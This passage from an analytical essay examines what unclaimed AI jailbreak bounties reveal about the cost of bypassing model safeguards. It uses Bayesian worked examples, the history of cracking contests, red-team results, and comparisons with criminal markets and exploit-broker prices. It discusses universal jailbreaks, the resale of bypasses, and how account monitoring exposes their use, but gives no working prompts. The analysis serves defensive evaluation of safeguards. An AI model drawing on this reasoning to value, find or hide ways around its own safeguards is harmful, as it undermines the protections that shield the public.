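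An unclaimed $50,000 reward is therefore evidence only against bypasses that cost less than $37,000. It can't rule out one that costs $44,000, because nobody had a reason to look for it. In principle, public credit could make the effective reward larger than the posted one, but here it would have to be worth more than $15,000, which seems unlikely when the winner has signed an NDA. Ozment acknowledged a version of this problem in a footnote, writing that the unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break because it also includes transaction costs and risk.

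People who find software bugs for a living seem to think about rewards in this way. In interviews for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), seven said that a programme's table of rewards was a poor guide to what they would earn, which depended more on how many bugs they expected to find and on bonuses and repeat payments. Three looked mainly at the payments for low- and medium-severity bugs because they thought they were unlikely to find a critical one. Raising the top reward would do little to attract these three, and a bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks offers them no smaller payments.

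The chance of success in the condition is also only the searcher's estimate. A company that advertises thousands of hours of failed attempts gives searchers a reason to lower that estimate, which could discourage people who would have tested the safeguards. The condition also assumes that searchers don't mind risk. Ozment made the same assumption because he knew of no evidence against it, but someone with rent to pay may want much better than break-even odds before risking a month's income. Both effects push the minimum that an unclaimed reward can establish below *qR + B*.

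Fixed costs also matter. Ozment called the cost of entry a significant disincentive, and cited auction research in which attracting one more bidder helped the auctioneer more than refining the rules. There is also some direct evidence that money brings in reports. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) found in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that Google received more high-value bugs when it raised its software rewards in July 2024. A lack of reports at the old rates would therefore not have meant that the software had no bugs.

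### Schneier's case against contests

Schneier (1998) argued in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* that contests are a terrible way to demonstrate security because the rules are usually unfair, nobody controls how the entrants analyse the system, and the prizes are rarely good incentives.

His example of unfair rules was FEAL, an encryption algorithm from the 1980s. Its designers published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person who could recover the original text. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly, by several methods, and Schneier says everyone agrees it was badly flawed. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows the algorithm and has some of the original text to compare with the encrypted version. Entrants faced a harder task, so the flawed cipher survived the contest. OpenAI's one-prompt rule for GPT-5.5 likewise required entrants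 to do more than an attacker would need to.

FEAL doesn't strictly disprove Schechter's bound, which applies only to the cost at the time and to attacks that would have earned the reward. As methods improve, a system that was expensive to break may become cheap to break within a few years. But a customer who had trusted FEAL because of the contest would have made a bad decision.

On the lack of control, Schneier asked whether ten people who each spend 100 hours on a contest have done 1,000 hours of analysis, since they may all have tried the same things or been incompetent. Researchers can address this by doing the searching themselves, as FAR.AI did when it compared four AI models. For the two models that the testers did not break, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search.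 The bound applies to an attacker who follows the same method.

On Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues assembled at random were universal, compared with 385 of the 500 that experts assembled. A lower bound on the cost of attack based on random search might therefore be much too high for an expert, even when the researchers know exactly how much searching they did.

Schneier's complaint about incentives is essentially the entry condition in words. He argued that skilled people doubt a sponsor will judge their work fairly, may lose the prize to someone else, and could instead take paid work or analyse a system they can publish about. He estimated that $10,000 would pay for only about two weeks of a competent analyst's time.

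Eric Michael Cordian, replying to Schneier on the cypherpunks mailing list, argued that a company has almost no interest in funding new research that would destroy its own product, and that it sets a modest prize to find out what existing tools can do. If he was right, an unclaimed reward is mainly evidence that existing methods fail, and is much weaker evidence about an attacker who can afford to develop new ones.

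Schneier made an exception for RSA's contests, which he considered fair and useful. He attributed this to researchers' existing interest in the underlying problems and the attention the contests drew to their work, rather than to the prize money. RSA offered $50,000 in prizes for breaking codes of different strengths, and a postgraduate student broke one in three and a half hours, according to *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US*, an Associated Press story in The Independent. That quick success showed that capable people were trying, which makes it more informative when a stronger code in the same contest stays unbroken.

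RSA's entrants could also be fairly sure of payment, because it is easy to check whether someone has recovered a secret message. Entrants to AI bounties can be less sure, because the company has to judge how harmful an answer is, and an NDA limits what they can publish if they win. However, Anthropic's payments for partial success provide some of the evidence that RSA's easier codes did, by showing that at least some entrants in 2024 could get past the classifiers.

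Some early sponsors rejected the inference. In 1996, Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, complained that security companies were using "hacker challenges" as marketing, and a newsletter printed his complaint with several sponsors' replies. In the reply about Netscape's bug bounty, the writer denied claiming that a product must be secure because nobody had won the prize. A sponsor that had offered $10,000 to anyone who could break into a Macintosh server said it meant the contest to raise awareness and never intended it as proof.

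Community ConneXion, which ran challenges to show that products were *insecure*, pointed out that insecurity is much easier to prove than security because a single counterexample is enough. Schechter's upper bound is likewise easier to establish than the lower one. One paid claim is enough for the upper bound, apart from some doubt about who the seller would deal with, while the lower bound depends on what everyone who didn't claim the reward was doing.

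Lie and Satyanarayanan, who give the most careful defence of contests in *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems*, accept much of this criticism. They blame the way vendors run contests and propose that an independent organisation run them instead. It would audit each product, open those that passed to public challenge under comparable rules, and issue certificates stating the reward and the time allowed. The certificates would expire, typically after a few years, because attackers' methods improve. A product that survived only a small reward and a short challenge would get a weak certificate.

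Lie and Satyanarayanan think larger rewards and longer challenges indicate stronger security, but they admit that nobody knows the exact relationship. They doubt that a system that survives ten months is ten times as secure as one that survives one month. Their claim is easier to defend than Schechter's lower bound because it lets a customer compare two products without treating the reward as the minimum dollar cost of an attack.

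### Finders who keep quiet

Schneier also imagined offering $10,000 to the first person who could break into his house and steal a book. If nobody did, burglars might not have heard of the contest or might have been busy. A burglar might also have got in, looked around, and decided to come back when there was something worth more than $10,000 to steal. *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, another reply on the cypherpunks list, gave this kind of waiting as a fourth objection to contests.

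A finder who keeps quiet is a more serious problem for Schechter's claim than a reward too small to attract searchers. Once people have found a bypass, the hours they spent no longer affect their decision, and they compare only the effective reward with what the bypass is worth to them. Suppose someone finds one in a weekend, at a cost of $2,000, and could make $200,000 from it. A $50,000 reward would go unclaimed, and the supposed minimum cost of $50,000 would be 25 times the actual cost. Ozment's rule still holds in this case because it applies only to assets worth no more than the reward.

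Lie and Satyanarayanan defend Schechter's claim by arguing that, unless all attackers collude, each has a reason to report before somebody else does. This argument is stronger for a bypass that is easy to find, since other people will probably find it too, than for one that takes rare skill. Schechter himself argued that if a finder sells a flaw to several buyers for less than the reward, one of them can report it to the company and keep the difference. He noted that this requires the company to accept anonymous reports. AI companies that vet their entrants and make them sign an NDA largely prevent buyers from doing this.

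Ozment thought Schechter had dismissed the opposite kind of resale too readily. A finder could report a flaw, collect the reward, and then sell the flaw to criminals who want to use it before the company fixes it. Ozment suggested holding back part of the reward if anyone exploited the flaw before the repair, but admitted that this would only make resale less likely.

The strongest answer is that criminals have to turn access into money. Ozment argued that this is so difficult that the reward may still be a finder's best offer, even when the information at risk is worth much more. In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Schechter and Smith note that thieves have to sell what they stole or collect a ransom, and that every transaction adds to the risk of getting caught.

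But Schechter and Smith also show how much a thief can gain by using one flaw repeatedly. In simplified notation, their formula for the value of a flaw to someone who robs similar victims one after another is:

E = (sL − cJ)/d

Here *s* is the chance that a theft succeeds, *L* is the value of the loot, *c* is the chance of conviction, *J* is the punishment in dollars, and *d* is the chance that each use exposes the flaw and gets it fixed. Suppose a thief has an 80% chance of stealing $10,000 each time, a 1% chance of a punishment equivalent to $100,000, and a 5% chance of exposing the flaw. Each theft is worth $7,000 on average, well below a $50,000 reward, but the flaw is worth $140,000 because the thief can expect to use it about 20 times. Schechter set this problem aside in the footnote about ten thefts.

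Under the same formula, doubling the chance of exposure to 10% halves the value of the flaw to $70,000. Anthropic points out that it could watch a live product for people who repeatedly trigger the classifiers. Such monitoring can make a bypass less valuable even if it doesn't make one harder to find.

The difficulty of cashing in is an obstacle for criminals who want money, and a larger one with a chatbot than with a bank's computers, because they have to turn the model's answers into a working attack before they can earn anything. Terrorists don't face the same obstacle. Schechter and Smith note that terrorists benefit from causing damage whether or not they can take anything, and are likely to believe they have less to lose if caught. Somebody who wants a biological weapon to kill people won't give up a working bypass for $50,000.

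## How far an unclaimed reward should shift belief

An unclaimed reward may not establish a firm minimum cost of attack, but it can still lower the probability that a particular attacker can afford a bypass. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the bounty equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

The hypothesis to test is that the cost to break, C, is less than the attacker payoff, V. If it is, the attacker can expect to profit from finding and using a bypass. If C is more than V, this attacker would lose money, although one with a larger payoff might not.

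Suppose first that C is below the effective reward. Searching is then profitable, and somebody will usually claim the reward. The *miss rate*, m, is the probability that nobody does, for any reason, including that a finder keeps quiet.

If C lies between the effective reward and V, searching pays for the attacker but not for a bounty hunter. The reward will then go unclaimed almost as surely as if no bypass existed, and the same is true if C is above V. An unclaimed reward therefore can't help anyone tell these two cases apart, and if they were equally likely before the bounty, they still are.

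### A worked example

The numbers in this example don't describe any actual AI model. C is equally likely to fall in each of four bands between $1,000 and $10 million, and V is $1 million. Before the bounty, the probability that the attacker can afford a bypass is 75%, since they can afford one in three of the four bands.

A company then runs a bounty with an effective reward of $100,000 and a miss rate of 0.1, and nobody claims it.

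| Cost to break | Probability before | Chance of silence | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000–10,000 | 25% | 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.5% |
| $10,000–100,000 | 25% | 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.5% |
| $100,000–1 million | 25% | 1 | 25 | 45.5% |
| $1–10 million | 25% | 1 | 25 | 45.5% |

The products add up to 55, and dividing each one by 55 gives the last column. The first three bands now hold about 55% of the probability, down from 75%. Nearly all of that 55% is in the third band, where nobody had a financial reason to look.

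The same steps give the other results. The hypothesis here is that the attacker *can* afford a bypass, so a likelihood ratio further below 1 is more reassuring. This is the reverse of the mousetrap example.

| Effective reward | Probability after, m = 0.1 | Likelihood ratio | Probability after, m = 0.5 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 68% | 0.7 | 71% | 0.83 |
| $100,000 | 55% | 0.4 | 67% | 0.67 |
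| $1 million | 23% | 0.1 | 60% | 0.5 |

There is a shortcut for any case where the effective reward is no larger than V:

likelihood ratio = 1 − a(1 − m)

Here *a* is the probability-weighted fraction of the attacker's affordable range that lies below the effective reward. At $100,000, two of the three bands lie below it, so *a* is 2/3. With a miss rate of 0.1, the ratio is 1 − (2/3 × 0.9), or 0.4.

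The reward determines *a*, the searchers largely determine *m*, and the formula multiplies the two effects. A company can therefore spend a lot on one and learn little because it neglected the other. If an effective reward of $1 million attracts so few capable people that the miss rate is 0.9, the reward going unclaimed lowers the probability only from 75% to 73%. If the effective reward is instead $10,000, but every expert searches and never misses anything worth that much, the probability falls to 67%. More searching can't lower it further at that reward. At $100,000, the lowest it can go is 50%.

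The earlier example of a posted $50,000 reward, worth $37,000 to a specialist, is closer to what companies offer. If the probability in each band is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 57% of the second band's probability lies below $37,000. If nobody claims the reward, the chance that the attacker can afford a bypass is then 61% with a miss rate of 0.1 and 69% with a miss rate of 0.5. That is some reassurance, but a company that was already worried about this attacker should still be worried.

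### How high the miss rate might be

No AI company has published a miss rate, and 0.1 is probably optimistic. Economic theory gives some idea why. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models a group of people who each decide whether to pay to search for something, knowing that only one finder will get the prize. In one example, a search succeeds half the time and costs between 0.25 and 1.25 times the prize, depending on the person. The people with the lowest costs spend an average of half the prize to find the object, so the search is clearly worthwhile.

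With ten people invited to search, nobody finds the object 52% of the time. That falls to 26% with 100 people, and is still 20% with an unlimited crowd. As the crowd grows, each person's chance of winning the prize falls, until those with the lowest costs only break even. On average only about three people search, and sometimes they all fail.

The chance of success is much higher if some people have costs close to zero, perhaps because they enjoy the work. When costs in the example start at zero, 100 invited people succeed more than 99% of the time. A few enthusiasts can therefore matter more than a long list of invitees. Inviting more people can even slightly reduce the chance of success, because the extra competition discourages people from entering. This effect disappears when the object is hard enough to find, as a bypass of good safeguards presumably is.

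The model also assumes that searchers succeed or fail independently, which is generous if many of them try the same things, as Schneier warned.

The number of entrants is a poor guide to the miss rate if most of them were never likely to succeed. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) argues that a small elite does most of the useful work in software bounties, and reports that only 4–5% of the bugs sent to the public programmes of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment. Trail of Bits is a security consultancy and recommends hiring consultants instead, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But if it is right about the elite, a bounty with 300 entrants from outside that group could have a higher miss rate than one with five entrants from within it.

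If nobody searches, the miss rate and the likelihood ratio are both 1. Ozment imagines a firm that advertises its product as more secure than a competitor's because people have reported four flaws in the competitor's product and none in its own. Only the competitor has been paying for reports. When the competitor offers $100 for a flaw in the firm's product, somebody soon supplies one.

A company could estimate its miss rate by planting weaknesses and counting how many the entrants find. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes planting bugs mainly as a cheap way to attract searchers, but notes that the finds would also show how many people are active and how far they have probed. If a company left ten known weaknesses in a test copy of its safeguards and entrants found eight, the miss rate for weaknesses of that difficulty would be roughly 0.2. However,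 nobody knows how hard the undiscovered bypasses are to find, and if the planted weaknesses are easier, the estimate will be too low.

Keeping a bounty open longer also lowers the miss rate, but with diminishing returns. The same paper cites research on software bounties in which the chance of finding a bug fell in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. If safeguard bounties follow the same pattern, a bounty with a miss rate of 0.5 after six months would have a miss rate of about 0.35 after a year. If people had stayed equally interested, it would be 0.25.

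Two unclaimed rounds, each with an effective reward of $100,000 and a miss rate of 0.5, would lower the attacker's probability to 60%, compared with 67% after one. This assumes that the second round brings in different people or different ideas. If the same entrants return with the same methods, the second unclaimed round adds almost no evidence.

### Other attackers and other starting points

The same unclaimed reward can be strong evidence about an attacker who stands to gain little and weak evidence about one who stands to gain a lot. The next table changes only the attacker's payoff, keeping the four equal bands and the miss rate of 0.1.

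| Attacker payoff | Probability before | After silence at $10,000 | After silence at $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 25% | 3% | 5% |
| $100,000 | 50% | 35% | 9% |
| $1 million | 75% | 68% | 55% |

An unclaimed bounty with an effective value of $10,000 nearly rules out an attacker whose payoff is $10,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.1, the same as for an effective $1 million bounty and a $1 million payoff. A company mainly worried about people with little to gain can therefore learn a lot from a fairly small bounty.

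Oddly, an unclaimed $100,000 reward appears slightly less reassuring in the top row than an unclaimed $10,000 reward, because the calculation uses the same miss rate for every bypass that costs less than the reward. With $100,000 on offer, more people would search, and they would be very unlikely to miss a bypass that costs $5,000. If the miss rate for the cheapest band is 0.01 instead, the probability falls to less than 1%.

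For an attacker with a payoff of more than $10 million, the probability of an affordable bypass starts at 100% and stays there, because such an attacker can afford every bypass in the example. This may underrate the best safeguards. Adding a fifth, equally likely band for a system that nobody can break at any price lowers the starting probability for the $1 million attacker from 75% to 60%. An unclaimed reward with an effective value of $100,000 then lowers it to 38% instead of 55%. The difference comes entirely from the starting probability, since the likelihood ratio is still 0.4.

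Readers of the published tests could reasonably choose quite different starting points. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at Britain's AI Security Institute, Davies said they had jailbroken every model they tried. One model took them about ten minutes, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Even at $500 an hour, seven hours of work costs $3,500, which is in the lowest band. That leaves out the two years the team had spent learning how to do it, but it is a reason to expect a well-prepared attacker could break most models cheaply.

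FAR.AI's results for the strongest models suggest the opposite. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that an attacker using its automated tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if there is one. The same method broke Grok 4.5 in every subject tested, at a cost of $58. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

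Suppose a pessimist gives the four bands probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, from cheapest to most expensive, and an optimist gives them 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Before the bounty, the pessimist thinks there is a 90% chance that an attacker with a payoff of $1 million can afford a bypass, and the optimist thinks there is a 60% chance. If an effective bounty of $100,000 goes unclaimed with a miss rate of 0.1, their estimates should fall to 73% and 45%. This narrows their disagreement only from 30 points to 28.

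Prior testing can also make a small bounty redundant. Someone who takes FAR.AI's $14,000 figure at face value already believes that C is above $10,000 for the two strongest models, so they would learn nothing if an effective bounty of $10,000 went unclaimed. But the figure applies only to FAR.AI's own method, so they could still learn something from a $10,000 bounty that attracted people with different methods.

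### When somebody claims the reward

A claimed reward should usually shift belief much more than an unclaimed one. If somebody claims the effective $100,000 in the worked example, and the company judged the report correctly, C must lie in one of the two lowest bands. The probability that the $1 million attacker could afford a bypass then rises from 75% to 100%.

Companies can misjudge which entries deserve the prize, but a claim is still strong evidence unless they do so often. Suppose the company pays for a false bypass 1% of the time when entrants have no real one. A claim then multiplies the odds that the attacker can afford a bypass by about 60, while an unclaimed reward divides them by only 2.5. Even if the company paid wrongly 20% of the time, a claim would raise the probability to 91%.

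Mistaken awards are a real possibility because Anthropic's grading of its 2024 test had weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues note that none of the successful attacks used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers. If a tester had won the main prize by exploiting the grading, the win would have been weaker evidence of danger than the calculation assumes.

A claim also shows what one finder would accept for a bypass, which may be much less than the cost of finding one from scratch. At $100 an hour, the time people spent on Anthropic's public challenge would have cost about $370,000, while the winning team accepted $20,000. A criminal who knew whom to hire would have spent far less than $370,000, because much of that time came from people who never got close, but one who had to find the right people by trial and error might have spent more than $20,000.

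Once the company has fixed the bypass, the claim is evidence about the earlier version of the system. Whether the repaired version is harder to break depends on how many similar bypasses remain, and a further period without a claim can help indicate how many do.

A single discovery can have a large effect even without a bounty. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its release on 9 June 2026, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't separate users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

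Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave no more help with malicious activity than other public models did. If that is correct, V was close to zero for most attackers. Finding a bypass proves that C is low enough for somebody, but whether this matters still depends on V, and the government and Anthropic seem to have disagreed about V.

### Differences in skill

So far we have assumed that finding a bypass costs everyone the same and that attackers differ from researchers only in what they stand to gain. They may also differ in ability, which could matter more than money.

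The objection makes an unclaimed reward *more* reassuring about many attackers. Suppose an attacker with a payoff of $1 million is so clumsy that every bypass costs ten times what it would cost a bounty hunter. This attacker can afford only bypasses that would cost a bounty hunter less than $100,000, so the middle row of the earlier table applies, and an unclaimed reward lowers the probability to 9% rather than 55%. Most people who would like a chatbot's help with a weapon are probably worse at jailbreaking than the specialists whom companies invite, so this is a fair point in favour of bounties.

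This reasoning fails if the clumsy attacker can hire someone competent or copy a method from the internet. FAR.AI found that some of its working jailbreaks used parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. A bounty hunter could find them too, so the larger worry is a method that a skilled person develops privately and then sells or gives to others.

Other attackers may be more skilled than the entrants. An attacker with a payoff of $100,000 who works at a tenth of the entrants' cost can afford any attack that would cost the entrants up to $1 million. The same unclaimed reward then leaves the probability at 55%, compared with 9% if the attacker and the entrants were equally skilled. Davies's team shows that a government can assemble this kind of expertise, and he expects dedicated attackers to become more sophisticated as defences improve.

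The need for skill also limits what a company can learn by raising the reward, because the people who can find a difficult bypass may have good jobs or work for a government that doesn't let them enter. Suppose an effective $1 million has a miss rate of 0.1 for the cheapest bypasses, 0.5 for the second band, and 0.9 for the third, which need rare skill. An unclaimed reward then lowers the probability for the $1 million attacker to 60%, compared with 23% when the miss rate is 0.1 for all three bands.

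Outside experts broke Anthropic's two-stage system and bounty entrants did not, which might be an example of such a high miss rate. But the experts' jailbreaks may instead have cost more to find than the effective reward, which would explain the result without a high miss rate.

So the objection is correct, but incentives still matter. The objection means a company has to compare an attacker's abilities with the entrants' before deciding which row of the table applies.

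### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that nobody looks for a bypass that costs more than the effective reward. Some people do, out of curiosity or to impress an employer, and Ozment noted that an ordinary user can stumble on a flaw at no cost. Silence is therefore a little more informative than the calculation implies. If such people would find and report a bypass in the $100,000–1 million band 10% of the time, silence at an effective $100,000 lowers the probability for the $1 million attacker to 52% instead of 55%.

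A larger simplification is that the calculation covers only the kind of bypass the bounty pays for, which usually excludes narrower ones. It also covers only the bounty's subject. Davies said his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. An unclaimed biology bounty on that model would have been no reason to trust its other safeguards.

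The probabilities in these tables also apply only to the system as it was during the bounty. A company that changes its classifiers a month later can't assume the result holds for the new version, even if it has good reason to think the new version is better.

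## What a working bypass is worth to criminals and states

The value of a bypass to attackers heavily affects how reassuring an unclaimed reward should be, but nobody publishes that value. A fraud gang, a state weapons programme and a group that wants to kill people would each value the same bypass differently. The best available estimates come from related markets, mainly those for stolen AI accounts and software attacks, and from the time a bypass might save.

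To set its bounty sensibly, a company needs at least a rough estimate of what a bypass is worth to attackers. In the model in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, the best bounty for a severe flaw depends partly on what malicious hackers expect to gain from it. A higher bounty makes honest researchers work harder, which raises the chance that one of them finds the flaw first.

In symbols, the attacker payoff is:

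V = G − A

Here *G* is the gain with the bypass and *A* is the gain from the next best option, both before the cost of finding the bypass. If a gang makes $20,000 a month with the help of an ordinary chatbot and would make $23,000 with an unrestricted one, its payoff from the bypass is $3,000 a month, even though all $23,000 comes from crime.

### Criminals who want money

Criminals often pay less than the official price for AI access. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports discounts that sometimes reach 70% to 90% off a normal subscription, from sellers who sign up with fake details or take over other people's accounts. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that some of the access comes from free sign-up bonuses and startup credits, so it costs the sellers very little. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cites a similar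 figure from the think tank ChinaTalk, which found that developers in mainland China could buy access to Claude for as little as 10% of the usual price.

These discounts are poor evidence about bypasses, because the buyer presumably gets the same guarded model as everyone else. Many of the Chinese buyers may have no official way to get it. But the discounts show that guarded models are useful to criminals. Alexander Feick of eSentire, a security company, says hacker crews use mainstream models for research, translation, emails and debugging, which lets them run more campaigns with fewer skilled people. A guarded model will do much of this work, since a request to translate an email can look the same whoever sends it. For these buyers *A* is already large, so *V* is small.

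Tools that promise unrestricted help cost more. FraudGPT, a chatbot for fraudsters, appeared in mid-2023 at a few hundred dollars a month, according to Rapid7, another security company. An ordinary chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month, though part of the difference probably pays for anonymity and fraud-specific features. Rapid7 adds that most buyers use FraudGPT for routine work such as writing scam messages, and that the product is increasingly a simple wrapper around jailbroken commercial models.

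At $300 a month, a customer would take almost ten years to spend the $35,000 that Anthropic offers for one universal jailbreak. If this price reflects what individual fraudsters will pay, few of them would outbid Anthropic.

### Selling one bypass to many buyers

A seller can sell the same bypass to many customers, so no single customer has to outbid Anthropic. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the Storm-2139 network, which altered the capabilities of AI services and resold access to other malicious actors. The sellers included instructions for making illicit images, such as sexual images of celebrities.

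Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that six people provided the infrastructure, using stolen customer credentials and software designed to get around the safeguards. It also lists seven users, four of whom allegedly made prohibited images. The other three don't appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules and may have wanted only the stolen access, so even the price of a service that includes a bypass can overstate what the bypass is worth.

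A reseller's expected takings are roughly:

np/d

Here *n* is the number of customers, *p* is the monthly price, and *d* is the chance each month that the company shuts the bypass down. Suppose 200 customers each pay $200 a month in advance, and *d* is 25%. The bypass lasts four months on average, so each customer pays about $800 and the seller takes in about $160,000. That is more than three times OpenAI's top reward of $50,000, although the seller also has to pay for accounts and hosting and might go to prison.

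Adding customers raises the takings only up to a point, because heavier use gives the company more chances to notice the bypass. If doubling the number of customers also doubled *d*, the seller would earn nothing extra. The seller also has to stop customers from copying the method and undercutting the price, which is a good reason to sell access through a service and keep the method secret.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied applications that run on "uncensored" models, which lack safeguards. One of these, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. If half of them paid, it took in about $140,000 a month. This revenue shows that people will pay for unrestricted chat, but it didn't reward anyone for finding a bypass, because the underlying models in the study are free to download.

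These figures are little help in estimating the value of a biology bypass, the subject of the largest AI bounties. A fraudster has no use for detailed answers about pathogens, so a biology bypass is worth almost nothing to nearly everyone in these markets. The exception would be a seller who knew someone with a use for it and was willing to sell to them. Criminal prices are more relevant to safeguards against hacking and fraud.

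### Exploit brokers and Apple

An *exploit* is working code that uses a software flaw to attack a device or program. *Exploit brokers* are companies that buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments. Several have published their prices, which are the closest thing to a market price for defeating someone else's protections.

The most expensive exploits are "zero-click" chains, which combine several flaws to take over a phone without its owner doing anything. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reports that Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, offers up to $9 million for one that works by text message. Crowdfense's top price in 2019 was $3 million. In 2023, the Russian broker Operation Zero raised its offer for phone exploit chains from $200,000 to $20 million and said the end user was a "non-NATO country", according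 to SecurityWeek.

Trend Micro's *Edge Under Siege* compiled brokers' price lists as of early 2026, except Crowdfense's, which it dates to 2024. Apple competes with these brokers for some of the same discoveries so it can fix the flaws. In November 2025 it doubled its top award to $2 million for attacks comparable to the most sophisticated spyware, and bonuses can take the total above $5 million.

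| Buyer and item | Price | Multiple of OpenAI's $50,000 | Multiple of Anthropic's $35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Zero: iPhone or Android exploit chain | Up to $20 million | 400 | 571 |
| Crowdfense: zero-click chain by text message | Up to $9 million | 180 | 257 |
| Crowdfense: zero-click iPhone chain | $5–7 million | 100–140 | 143–200 |
| Apple: top award with bonuses | More than $5 million | More than 100 | More than 143 |
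| Apple: top award without bonuses | $2 million | 40 | 57 |
| Crowdfense: Microsoft Word or Excel | $500,000 | 10 | 14 |
| Crowdfense: Cisco or Fortinet firewall or router | $100,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Crowdfense: home router | $50,000 | 1 | 1.4 |

AI companies offer hundreds of times too little if a bypass is worth the price in the top row, and about the market rate if it is worth the price in the bottom row. None of the lists Trend Micro compiled includes a price for bypassing a language model, so the comparison depends on which exploit a bypass most resembles.

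Maximum prices are also partly advertising. Apple has paid more than $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of about $44,000 each. That is less than OpenAI would pay for one universal jailbreak. Security researchers choosing between a year on Apple's products and a year on AI safeguards would consider this average and their chance of earning anything, as well as the $2 million maximum.

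Completed sales to brokers rarely become public, but one criminal case revealed some prices. Peter Williams, a manager at the American defence contractor Trenchant, stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to the broker Operation Zero. He signed a contract for about $240,000 for the first in 2022 and another for $2 million in December 2023, according to court documents cited in Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. The $2 million was in line with a reward the broker had advertised, so at least some published prices are close to what brokers agree to pay.

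As with a bounty, a seller has to discount a broker's price for the chance of not being paid. Williams's contracts were worth up to $4 million, but he received $1.3 million, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He probably received less partly because investigators caught him before the last payment was due. He also had to forfeit the money and go to prison, though someone who sells their own discovery may not be breaking any law.

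Brokers also resell what they buy, so a broker with several customers can afford to pay more than any one of them would. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* describes the company that bought Williams's tools as one that openly advertises itself as a reseller to various customers, including the Russian government. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company passed some of the tools on to at least one unauthorised user. Williams also discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians.

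Some ordinary deals are much smaller. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an unsigned essay, cites Wired's reporting that the spyware company Hacking Team paid $45,000 for an Adobe Flash exploit. That price is between Anthropic's top reward and OpenAI's.

### What the price lists can and cannot show

Software bounties also have an incentive gap. Trend Micro calculates that the broker Crowdfense offers roughly 20 to 40 times as much for a phone exploit as Pwn2Own, Trend Micro's hacking contest, and two to five times as much for a home router exploit. Trend Micro competes with brokers to buy flaws, so it has an interest in how these comparisons look. It argues that people who sell to it accept less partly because they get public credit and know that nobody will use their work in an attack.

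Apple has narrowed the gap between its rewards and brokers' prices. Crowdfense offers $5–7 million for an iPhone chain, which is 2.5 to 3.5 times Apple's basic top award, and Apple's bonuses could make up the difference for some discoveries. So a product's owner can come close to a broker's price if it is willing to spend millions.

A broker's price can still be far below the attacker payoff, because it depends on both how hard the exploit is to find and how useful it is. Trend Micro says a firewall exploit is worth far more to its user than the $100,000 Crowdfense pays, and that attackers have used single exploits of this kind against hundreds of victims. The same could be true of AI bypasses. FAR.AI's testers broke two leading models for less than $300 each, and nobody would pay a broker $1 million for something they could find for $300, even if it saved them $1 million.

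Zero-click phone exploits are probably the wrong comparison for a bypass. An attacker who controls a phone can read its owner's messages for months, whereas a bypass produces text that the attacker still has to put to use.

A bypass may also stop working sooner than a phone exploit. An AI company runs its model on its own servers and can change the safeguards for every user at once, whereas a phone maker must wait for people to install an update. Operation Zero allowed for the risk of a fix in its contracts. For one exploit it agreed to pay Williams $300,000 first and $200,000 later in two instalments, and in another case it agreed to $10,000 a month for at least three months of support. A broker buying an AI bypass would presumably hold back more of the price or offer less.

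If a tool is worth $100,000 in its first month and its monthly value then falls by 5% a month, it is worth $2 million in total. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026) suggests about that rate of decline for phone exploits, though it presents its figures as rough aids to judgement. If the value instead falls by 50% a month, which might be more realistic for a bypass of a well-monitored model, the total is $200,000. This difference alone would move a bypass from Apple's row of the table to somewhere between the rows for a firewall and Microsoft Word.

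Another drawback is that using a bypass leaves account records, because every question goes to the AI company's servers, where automated systems can look for suspicious patterns. Microsoft described this kind of monitoring in its complaint, and traced three of the seven alleged users to Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. A government with a secret weapons programme would be reluctant to leave its scientists' questions on a foreign company's computers, even under a false name.

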